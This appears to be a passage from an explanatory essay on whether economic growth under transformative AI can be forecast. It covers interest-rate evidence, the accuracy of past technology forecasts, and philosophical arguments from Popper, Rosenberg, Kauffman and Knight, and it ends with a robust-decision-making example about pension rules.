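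Earlier studies found a weak or even negative relationship between growth and real interest rates. Chow and colleagues argue that those studies measured real rates badly because they estimated expected inflation from past inflation. In September 2023, American prices had risen 3.7 percent over the previous year, but professional forecasters expected 2.7 percent for the next, so the old method would have put the real rate one percentage point too low. They instead used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, and surveys of long-term inflation forecasts in 89 countries. They found that higher real rates go with higher expected growth, and that actual growth also tends to be higher over the following ten to twenty years. The second finding is less secure because inflation-linked bonds are recent and twenty-year periods that start a year apart mostly overlap.

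In a January 2023 post, Chow and colleagues concluded from low interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Later that year, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used a 30-year real rate of 1.6 percent as evidence that it was unlikely. Basil Halperin said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that the rate had reached 2.75 percent by 31 March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He still considered this far too low for investors to be confident of 30 percent growth within the next 20 years or so. He added that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5 percent growth.

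It is also hard to tell whether investors give explosive growth a modest probability. Suppose there is a probability p that, well before a 30-year bond matures, growth explodes or everyone dies. In those futures the repayment is worth almost nothing to its owner, so the bond loses about a fraction p of its value. Its yearly interest rate rises by roughly

−log(1 − p) / 30

which is 0.35 percentage points if p is 10 percent and 2.3 points if p is 50 percent. Ordinary changes in government borrowing or monetary policy could easily hide the smaller figure. If the whole rise from 1.6 to 2.75 percent came from such beliefs, it would imply that investors had gone from ignoring these futures to giving them a probability of about 29 percent.

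AI does not seem to have caused the rise, however. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. It has risen by roughly 1 percentage point in the United States since 2020. Over the three-day periods around major AI releases, it fell by a total of between 0.23 and 0.35 points. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and news about monetary policy for none of it. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle. Their method would miss any effect of AI that builds up between releases, such as the effect of heavy borrowing to build data centres, which Halperin thinks is probably raising rates already.

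Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 of these releases between November 2022 and December 2025 and found that long-term interest rates fell around them. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and rates stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

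In the simple model, this means each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. If the effects on growth were permanent, thirty releases would have removed 1.5 percentage points, most of the expected growth in income per person. Investors seem unlikely to have become so pessimistic while spending so heavily on AI, so the simple model is probably incomplete.

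One possibility economists have suggested is that the gains from AI will go mainly to shareholders, while the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds fear for their wages and save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a model of this kind by Caleb Maresca, in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* introduces another possibility, that good news about AI makes the government's debt safer, so investors accept a lower return on it. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) builds on an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study and finds that rates fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download and run. That would fit an explanation based on who receives the gains,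 though it does not prove one.

New goods complicate the inference further. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept a version of this point, because in Trammell's model of new goods, people who expect to be rich still have a reason to save. Uncertainty also encourages saving. Extinction risk raises interest rates in all of Chow and colleagues' models, but fast growth does not always.

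Markets may also be slow to reflect beliefs about AI because investors have little reason to bet on those beliefs. An investor who expects explosive growth in 2040 could bet against long-term bonds, but the money would arrive when the investor was already rich or had died. The investor would do better to spend more now, but one person's spending is too small to move interest rates. The bet could pay off sooner if other investors came to expect the same growth, but counting on this requires predicting their opinions as well as the technology.

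If explosive growth would benefit ordinary savers, then interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not confidently expect it soon. But rates are little help in judging whether investors think its probability is 1 percent or 15 percent.

### How accurate were earlier technology forecasts?

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had a panel judge the list, and it found that fewer than half of the predictions had come true in time. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications, such as pocket phones, were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Computing may have been easier to predict because chips improved so steadily.

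Hit rates like these depend on how the judges interpret vague predictions. Kahn and Wiener predicted more mechanised housekeeping and new or improved materials for appliances, both of which were almost certain to appear within 33 years. Omissions also don't lower a hit rate, so someone who correctly predicted ten minor inventions but missed the most important one would get a perfect score.

In 2013, Shannon Fye and co-authors compared a larger collection of technology forecasts. Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate, and quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Predicted dates were about as likely to be too late as too early. Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than the rest.

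Luke Muehlhauser reviewed past forecasting exercises for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2019. Many forecasts ten or more years ahead were too imprecise to judge, and few came with probabilities. Usually there was also no simple forecasting method to compare them with, which matters because an 80 percent hit rate is impressive if a naive forecaster would have got 30 percent, but disappointing if the naive forecaster would have got 90. Muehlhauser concluded that the evidence is too weak to show how accurate or inaccurate long-range forecasters are.

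Growth forecasts are easier to score, because statistical agencies publish the outcome. Giang Ho and Paolo Mauro found in 2016 that the IMF's growth forecasts tended to be too optimistic, and more so at longer horizons. Ayhan Kose and co-authors found that long-term growth forecasts from 1998 to 2018 also tended to be too optimistic. These forecasters were mostly extending recent growth, and few of their errors were related to a new technology. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that economists are habitually too cautious about growth.

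### Recent forecasts of AI

By contrast, recent forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most, but he still expected the best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, to be 32 percent by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 percent by September.

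These misses are not independent, since one surprise about the general pace of progress would make many forecasts too low at once, and eighteen months is a short period. Still, they make the probabilities that the Karger survey reported for the rapid scenario, 13 percent from superforecasters and 14 percent from economists, look too low. A similar panel surveyed in February 2026 gave that scenario a higher probability.

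A higher probability of the rapid scenario would change the economists' growth forecasts little. Weighting their median forecasts for the three scenarios by the probabilities they assigned gives growth of 2.5 percent to 2030. If they had put 50 percent on the rapid scenario and divided the rest as before, the figure would be 2.8 percent. The February panel's forecasts of economic outcomes barely differed from those in the main survey. The result depends most on the assumption that even rapid progress brings growth of only 3.3 percent, which Todd's results do not test.

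Of the examples Todd discusses, the revenue forecast is the closest to an economic one. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had passed $100 billion by July. That is a substantial miss for two companies, but $100 billion is only about 0.3 percent of American GDP, and much of it comes from abroad. A forecaster could therefore have been badly wrong about AI revenue and still predicted national growth almost exactly.

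Forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy have barely been tested in this way. Some do not specify when the effect should appear. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over the ten years "following widespread business adoption", but economists could disagree for years about when that period began. Acemoglu's forecast has clear dates, but an extra 0.07 points a year is smaller than the rounding in the official productivity figures. Growth of 1 percent a year until 2034 would therefore not show whether he was right. Only the boldest forecasts are easy to check, because 30 percent growth by 2035 would be obvious.

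Conditional forecasts are also hard to test, because only the forecast for the scenario that occurs can be checked. The economists' forecasts for 2025–29 can be scored in early 2030. If AI progress is moderate, their forecast of 3.3 percent growth under rapid progress will remain untested. If progress is rapid and growth averages 3.3 percent, their number will be right, but showing that AI caused the growth will take further evidence, since the American economy grew about 4 percent a year in the late 1990s without it.

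## Arguments that technological change cannot be forecast

Several philosophers and economists have argued that nobody can forecast technological change, even in principle. If they are right, better data or methods would not fix forecasters' mixed record. The implications for growth models depend on whether these arguments rule out forecasts of total output or only forecasts of particular inventions.

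### Predicting future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known case in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. He was attacking "historicism", his name for theories such as Marx's that claim to predict the course of history from laws of development. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, lists the steps of the argument:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
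2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore historicism fails.

Popper's argument depends mostly on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. He defended it by saying that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". He admitted that this was not a proof, but said he had one elsewhere. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on the preface, quotes the proof's conclusion that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, if a machine could work out on Monday what it would find on Friday, it would already have found it. Popper extended this to whole societies, which he treated as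 groups of interacting predictors.

This rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance, but forecasters could still know roughly when people will make it, or how many discoveries they will make. Biologists could not have written out the human genome when they began the Human Genome Project in 1990, but they planned to finish sequencing it within 15 years and declared the project complete after 13. An idea production function is the same kind of forecast, since it gives the pace of discovery without describing the discoveries.

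A growth forecast needs only the pace of advances, as long as growth comes from many small ones. Suppose researchers work on 1,000 independent projects, each with a 10 percent chance of success, and every success adds 0.01 percent to output. On average, 100 succeed and output rises 1 percent. About two-thirds of the time, the rise is between 0.9 and 1.1 percent. Now suppose they work on a single project with a 10 percent chance of adding 10 percent to output. The average rise is still 1 percent, but the actual rise is either zero or 10 percent. A transformative technology is more like the single project, so Popper's argument is strongest for the technologies that would change growth most.

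McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not foresee what people would learn about growing food. Malthus underestimated how fast farming would improve, so forecasts of the pace of discovery can also fail badly, but Popper's logic does not show that they must. A contemporary of Malthus who expected harvests to keep up with population would have been right without knowing anything about artificial fertiliser.

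Popper wrote that his conclusion applies only to the extent that new knowledge influences events, and that economists can still predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. Many of the growth models above make such conditional predictions. Jones and Tonetti, for example, calculate what happens if machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and Hanson works out the consequences of brain emulation without saying when it will arrive. Forecasting growth in 2050 also requires judging whether the conditions will hold by then.

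### Describing the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) illustrates Popper's point about content with a story. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that this description has already invented the wheel, so nobody can invent it later.

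MacIntyre argued that nobody can predict an invention before it exists, because predicting it requires saying what it is, and saying what it is amounts to inventing it. He applied this argument only to inventions that depend on a radically new concept.

The history of flight counts against the premise that describing something amounts to inventing it. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley sketched an aircraft with fixed wings, a tail and a separate means of propulsion, 104 years before the Wright brothers flew. The laser is a less clear case. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg notes in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that Albert Einstein worked out the underlying physics in 1916, about 45 years before engineers developed the technology. But Einstein described a way atoms emit light, not a device.

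Forecasters can also misjudge the engineering of an invention they are able to describe. Rosenberg gives the example of a committee that the US National Academy of Sciences set up in 1940 to assess gas turbines for aircraft. The committee concluded that turbines were impractical because they would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with just over one pound for existing engines. Within a year, the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

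Many inventions can be identified by what they do. The description "a drug that slows ageing" is specific enough for a demographer to estimate the drug's effect on population, although nobody knows which molecule it would be. The wheel is unusual because anyone who understands the idea more or less knows how to make one.

MacIntyre's argument is harder to answer when nobody can yet say what the invention would be for. A doctor in 1800 could have hoped for a cure for infections, but could hardly have predicted gene sequencing, because nobody knew that genes existed. Nobody has measured how much past growth came from such inventions. If the share is large, forecasts built from a list of foreseeable technologies will tend to leave out a large part of future growth. Forecasts that extrapolate total output will include it as long as such inventions keep arriving at the usual pace.

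### Uncertainty after an invention works

Rosenberg argues that much of the uncertainty about a technology remains after someone has shown that it works. New technologies are usually primitive at first, so their value depends on later improvements. The first electronic digital computer, ENIAC, had 18,000 vacuum tubes. If a tube lasted 20,000 hours on average, one would have failed about every 67 minutes. Around 1950 the usual view was that a few computers could satisfy world demand, and Rosenberg thinks this was reasonable for machines like ENIAC. People failed to foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become.

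The value of an invention can also depend on another one that does not exist yet. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, at first refused to apply for a patent on the laser because light had never mattered to telephones. Light became important to telephones only after engineers developed glass fibres that could carry it over long distances. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once. The first optical fibre cable carried 40,000 in 1988, and those of the early 1990s carried nearly 1.5 million.

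Finally, users have to discover what a technology is good for. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to carry private messages to places that wires could not reach, such as ships. David Sarnoff saw that it could bring news and music into every home. Doctors first used beta blockers for two heart conditions and now use them for more than 20 conditions, some unrelated to the heart.

Rosenberg calls his evidence anecdotal, and he chose his examples from the most important innovations of the twentieth century, so the sample favours technologies that people underestimated. He also says that the vast majority of attempts to innovate fail, and that some technically successful inventions disappoint. Concorde flew superbly but cost British and French taxpayers billions of dollars, and optical fibre worsened the prospects for communication satellites in the 1980s. His cases show that early estimates can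 be far too low, but they don't show that early estimates are usually too low.

In the mid-1990s, Rosenberg also made a forecast, based on the fact that electricity had taken about 40 years to raise productivity in factories. He counted the computer age from the microprocessor in 1970, which made it only about 25 years old, and suggested that its main economic benefits might still be to come. American productivity growth sped up from about 1996. One success could be luck, but he reached this conclusion without having to predict any new uses for computers.

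Rosenberg's argument weakens the task formula behind Acemoglu's forecast more than it weakens forecasts based on cost trends such as Wright's law. The task formula adds up savings only from uses that people already know about. Cost trends depend on steady improvements to existing products, which received about 80 percent of research and development spending in surveys Rosenberg cites.

### Uses that nobody can list

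The biologist Stuart Kauffman, the economist Roger Koppl and several co-authors base a more general argument on Kauffman's idea of the "adjacent possible", meaning everything one step away from what already exists. Powered aircraft entered the adjacent possible once gliders and light engines existed. Each new invention brings further ones within reach.

In *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013), Kauffman argues that no algorithm can list all the uses of a screwdriver, because their number is indefinite and, unlike whole numbers, they have no natural order. In *Economic Opportunity and Evolution* (2014), Felin, Kauffman and colleagues give examples such as opening a can of paint, wedging a door, or tying the screwdriver to a stick to spear fish and renting out the spear for 5 percent of the catch. They add that probability theory needs a sample space, which is the full set of possible outcomes.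 If nobody can list the possible uses, the sample space is unknown ("we typically do not know what can happen"), and nobody can assign probabilities to them.

The claim that no algorithm can list the uses is too strong. A computer could in principle print every possible text of up to 200 words, which would include every use that someone could describe in that length. The difficulty is picking out the uses that would work, which is still a serious obstacle because each one has to be tested in a world that keeps changing.

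It is also doubtful that an unknown sample space rules out all probabilities. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, building on work by Alan Turing, published a way to estimate the chance of meeting something new without a list of what might turn up. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies and 50 species appear only once, the next butterfly has about a 5 percent chance of belonging to a new species. The method works only if the next butterfly comes from the same population, and it doesn't indicate what a new species will look like.

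A forecaster can also choose broader categories. Average growth over the next thirty years will either exceed 5 percent or not, whatever people invent, so these two outcomes form a complete sample space. New goods can change what GDP growth means, but the same approach works for death rates or energy use.

*Economics for a creative world*, a reply to critics by the argument's proponents, acknowledges that, strictly speaking, the argument applies only to models that need a fixed set of variables. These include models that try to track every good in the economy, but it is less clear that they include models that track only totals.

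### An equation for the number of goods

Kauffman and Koppl have themselves proposed an equation for a total. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, count the number of different goods in the economy and ignore what they are. People tinker with existing goods, alone or in groups of up to four, and each attempt has a small fixed chance of producing something worthwhile:

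new goods = P × (goods/36 + pairs/144 + groups of three/324 + groups of four/576)

Here P is about 0.0006, and "pairs" means the number of different pairs that the existing goods can form. Fifty goods can form 1,225 pairs and 230,300 groups of four. The equation then gives:

| Existing goods | New goods in the next step | Steps until the number doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 54 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 8 |
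| 200 | 70 | 2 |

A step in the model does not correspond to a year. Each doubling of the number of goods makes growth about eight times as fast, because the number of groups of four rises sixteenfold. Change is therefore slow for a very long time and then explosive. Koppl and his co-authors conclude that something like the Industrial Revolution was bound to happen eventually and needed no special cause such as English institutions or religion.

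To compare this with history, Koppl and colleagues replace A, the productivity term in a Cobb-Douglas production function, with the number of goods. With suitable parameters, the model roughly follows world GDP from AD 1 to 2015. This is limited support, because the model has nine parameters and takes population from historical estimates, so it does not have to explain the part of output growth that comes from population growth. *Explaining Technology* (Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues, 2023) develops the model at book length and again tests it on 2,000 years of GDP.

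The claim that an explosion was inevitable depends on how the model treats goods that disappear. Koppl and his co-authors use only the net increase. *The TAP equation* (2022), named after the theory of the adjacent possible, studies a version in which a fixed share of goods vanishes at every step. If that share is 1 percent, an economy with 50 goods loses 0.5 a step and gains only 0.28, so it shrinks. Gains exceed losses only above about 61 goods, so an economy that starts with 65 eventually explodes under the same P.

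The equation cannot hold for ever either. With 10,000 goods, it implies more than 400 million new ones in a single step. *Dynamics of a birth–death process based on combinatorial innovation*, which studies a related model, recommends reading infinity as a sudden rise to a very large but finite number. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) describes work in which ageing effects prevent the explosion in some cases. Weitzman's model of research adds another limit, since people have to test the combinations, whereas in Koppl's equation tinkering takes no time or money.

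A model can use a fixed probability of success, P, even if nobody can assign probabilities to new uses, provided that P is an average success rate inferred from past totals. But the model then depends on that rate staying the same, and the timing of the explosion depends on its size. Halving P roughly doubles the wait, so someone living in the slow period could predict the pattern and still be wrong about the date by thousands of years. Koppl and his co-authors do not predict what comes next, and they describe explaining the past as easier.

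### Uncertainty without probabilities

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight separated risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. An insurer can work out the chance that a house will burn down from the records of thousands of similar houses. An entrepreneur who launches a new product has no such records, because the situation is nearly unique. Economists now call this kind of uncertainty Knightian uncertainty.

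John Maynard Keynes took a similar view. He wrote in a 1937 article that there was no scientific basis for calculating any probability for matters such as a European war or the date at which a new invention would become obsolete, and that "we simply do not know" about them.

The usual reply comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who argued in the 1920s that people reveal the probabilities they assign by the bets they accept. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if growth becomes explosive this century. Someone who would buy it for anything up to $10, and sell it for anything above that, is acting as if the probability were 10 percent. But a person might reasonably buy only below $2, sell only above $30, and refuse to trade in between. Those prices suggest a probability between 2 and 30 percent, but no best guess within that range.

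Based on past growth, the probability of another acceleration this century is 2 percent if a forecaster looks back 10,000 years and about 30 percent if they look back only 300. Reporting both figures is more honest than reporting their average.

Such a wide range can still be useful. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would save $100 billion if growth became explosive. It is worth buying if the probability of explosive growth is above 1 percent, which is true at both ends of the range. If the precaution would save only $10 billion, it is worth buying only if the probability is above 10 percent. The range includes probabilities on both sides of 10 percent, so it would be worth spending money to narrow it.

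### When people change their behaviour

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that relations estimated under one policy can break down under another, because people adapt. Suppose that

unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose that while people expect 2 percent inflation, the data show that 6 percent inflation lowers unemployment from 5 percent to 3 percent. A government might then aim for 6 percent inflation permanently, but people would come to expect it, and unemployment would return to 5 percent. Economists call this the Lucas critique. McDonough describes a similar case, in which Marx's published predictions of revolution gave capitalists a reason to change their practices and prevent it.

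Lucas wrote about government policy, but a new technology can change behaviour just as much. The 1960 formula that predicted an infinite population failed because people had begun to have fewer children as they grew richer. Today's growth models could fail in the same way. For instance, the estimate that p is about −2 is based on research done by people, and it might not hold if machines did the research.

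Lucas's remedy was to build models from things that policy does not alter, mainly people's preferences and the available technology. This works less well for transformative technological change, because technology itself changes. That leaves only preferences, and economists do not know how quickly people will tire of goods that do not exist yet.

Still, an aggregate can be steadier than the relations behind it. American income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year while the monetary system, the size of government, family size and the main technologies all changed. A forecaster who extrapolated that growth rate would have done well for 150 years. The Lucas critique is a reason to expect that this steady growth could end, but it does not indicate when, or whether growth would then rise or fall.

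### Planning without a forecast

If these arguments were fully sound, they would count against a forecast of 2 percent growth as much as against one of 30 percent. Planners could not safely assume that the past trend will continue, because that assumption is also a prediction about future knowledge.

Rosenberg suggests asking which incentives and institutions would help people resolve the uncertainty sooner. One answer is to try several approaches at once. If each of ten research programmes has an independent 10 percent chance of success, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will succeed. But an article on BBVA OpenMind points out that knowing research has unexpected benefits hardly helps in deciding how much public money to spend on it.

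For larger decisions, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method called robust decision making, which they applied to long-term policy in a 2003 book. Analysts simulate each policy under many futures, look for those in which it does badly, then revise it and try again. They want a policy that does tolerably well across a wide range of futures, even if another would do better in the most likely one.

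Suppose a government is choosing a rule for raising state pensions over the next thirty years. Pensions now cost 5 percent of GDP, and the numbers of workers and pensioners stay the same. The government requires that pensions cost no more than 8 percent of GDP, do not lose purchasing power, and do not fall below half their present level relative to output per worker. The last requirement means that they must cost at least 2.5 percent of GDP. The table shows their cost after thirty years.

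| How pensions rise | Output shrinks 1% a year | Output grows 2% a year | Output grows 8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2% a year above prices | 12.2% | 5% | 0.9% |
| With prices only | 6.8% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| With output per worker | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| With output per worker, but never below today's purchasing power | 6.8% | 5% | 5% |

A fixed rise of 2 percent a year works well if the usual forecast is right. But if output shrinks, pensions become unaffordable, and if output grows quickly, pensioners fall far behind everyone else. Raising pensions only with prices also leaves pensioners behind if output grows quickly. Linking pensions to output per worker keeps their cost at 5 percent of GDP, but pensioners' purchasing power falls by 26 percent if output shrinks. The last rule meets all three requirements on every path, so the government does not have to say how likely each path is, although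 the rule costs more than a simple link to output if the economy shrinks. It would also work under explosive growth, because pensions would still cost 5 percent of GDP.

The next step is to look for a future in which the chosen rule fails. Suppose a treatment for ageing raises life expectancy from 80 to 100, and people still retire at 65. They then draw a pension for 35 years instead of 15, and once the population has adjusted, pensions cost 11.7 percent of GDP even if output grows 2 percent a year. The government could add a rule that the retirement age rises with life expectancy. If people who live to 100 work from 20 to 80, there are still three years of work for each year of retirement, and the cost stays at 5 percent.

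This method still requires judgement about what could happen. Analysts cannot test a policy against a future that nobody has thought of, and if they include every disaster they can imagine, no policy will pass. For example, if output shrank by 5 percent a year for thirty years, the pension guarantee would cost 23 percent of GDP. The government would have to decide whether such a collapse is likely enough to plan for, which is still a judgement about probability, though a much rougher one than a growth forecast.
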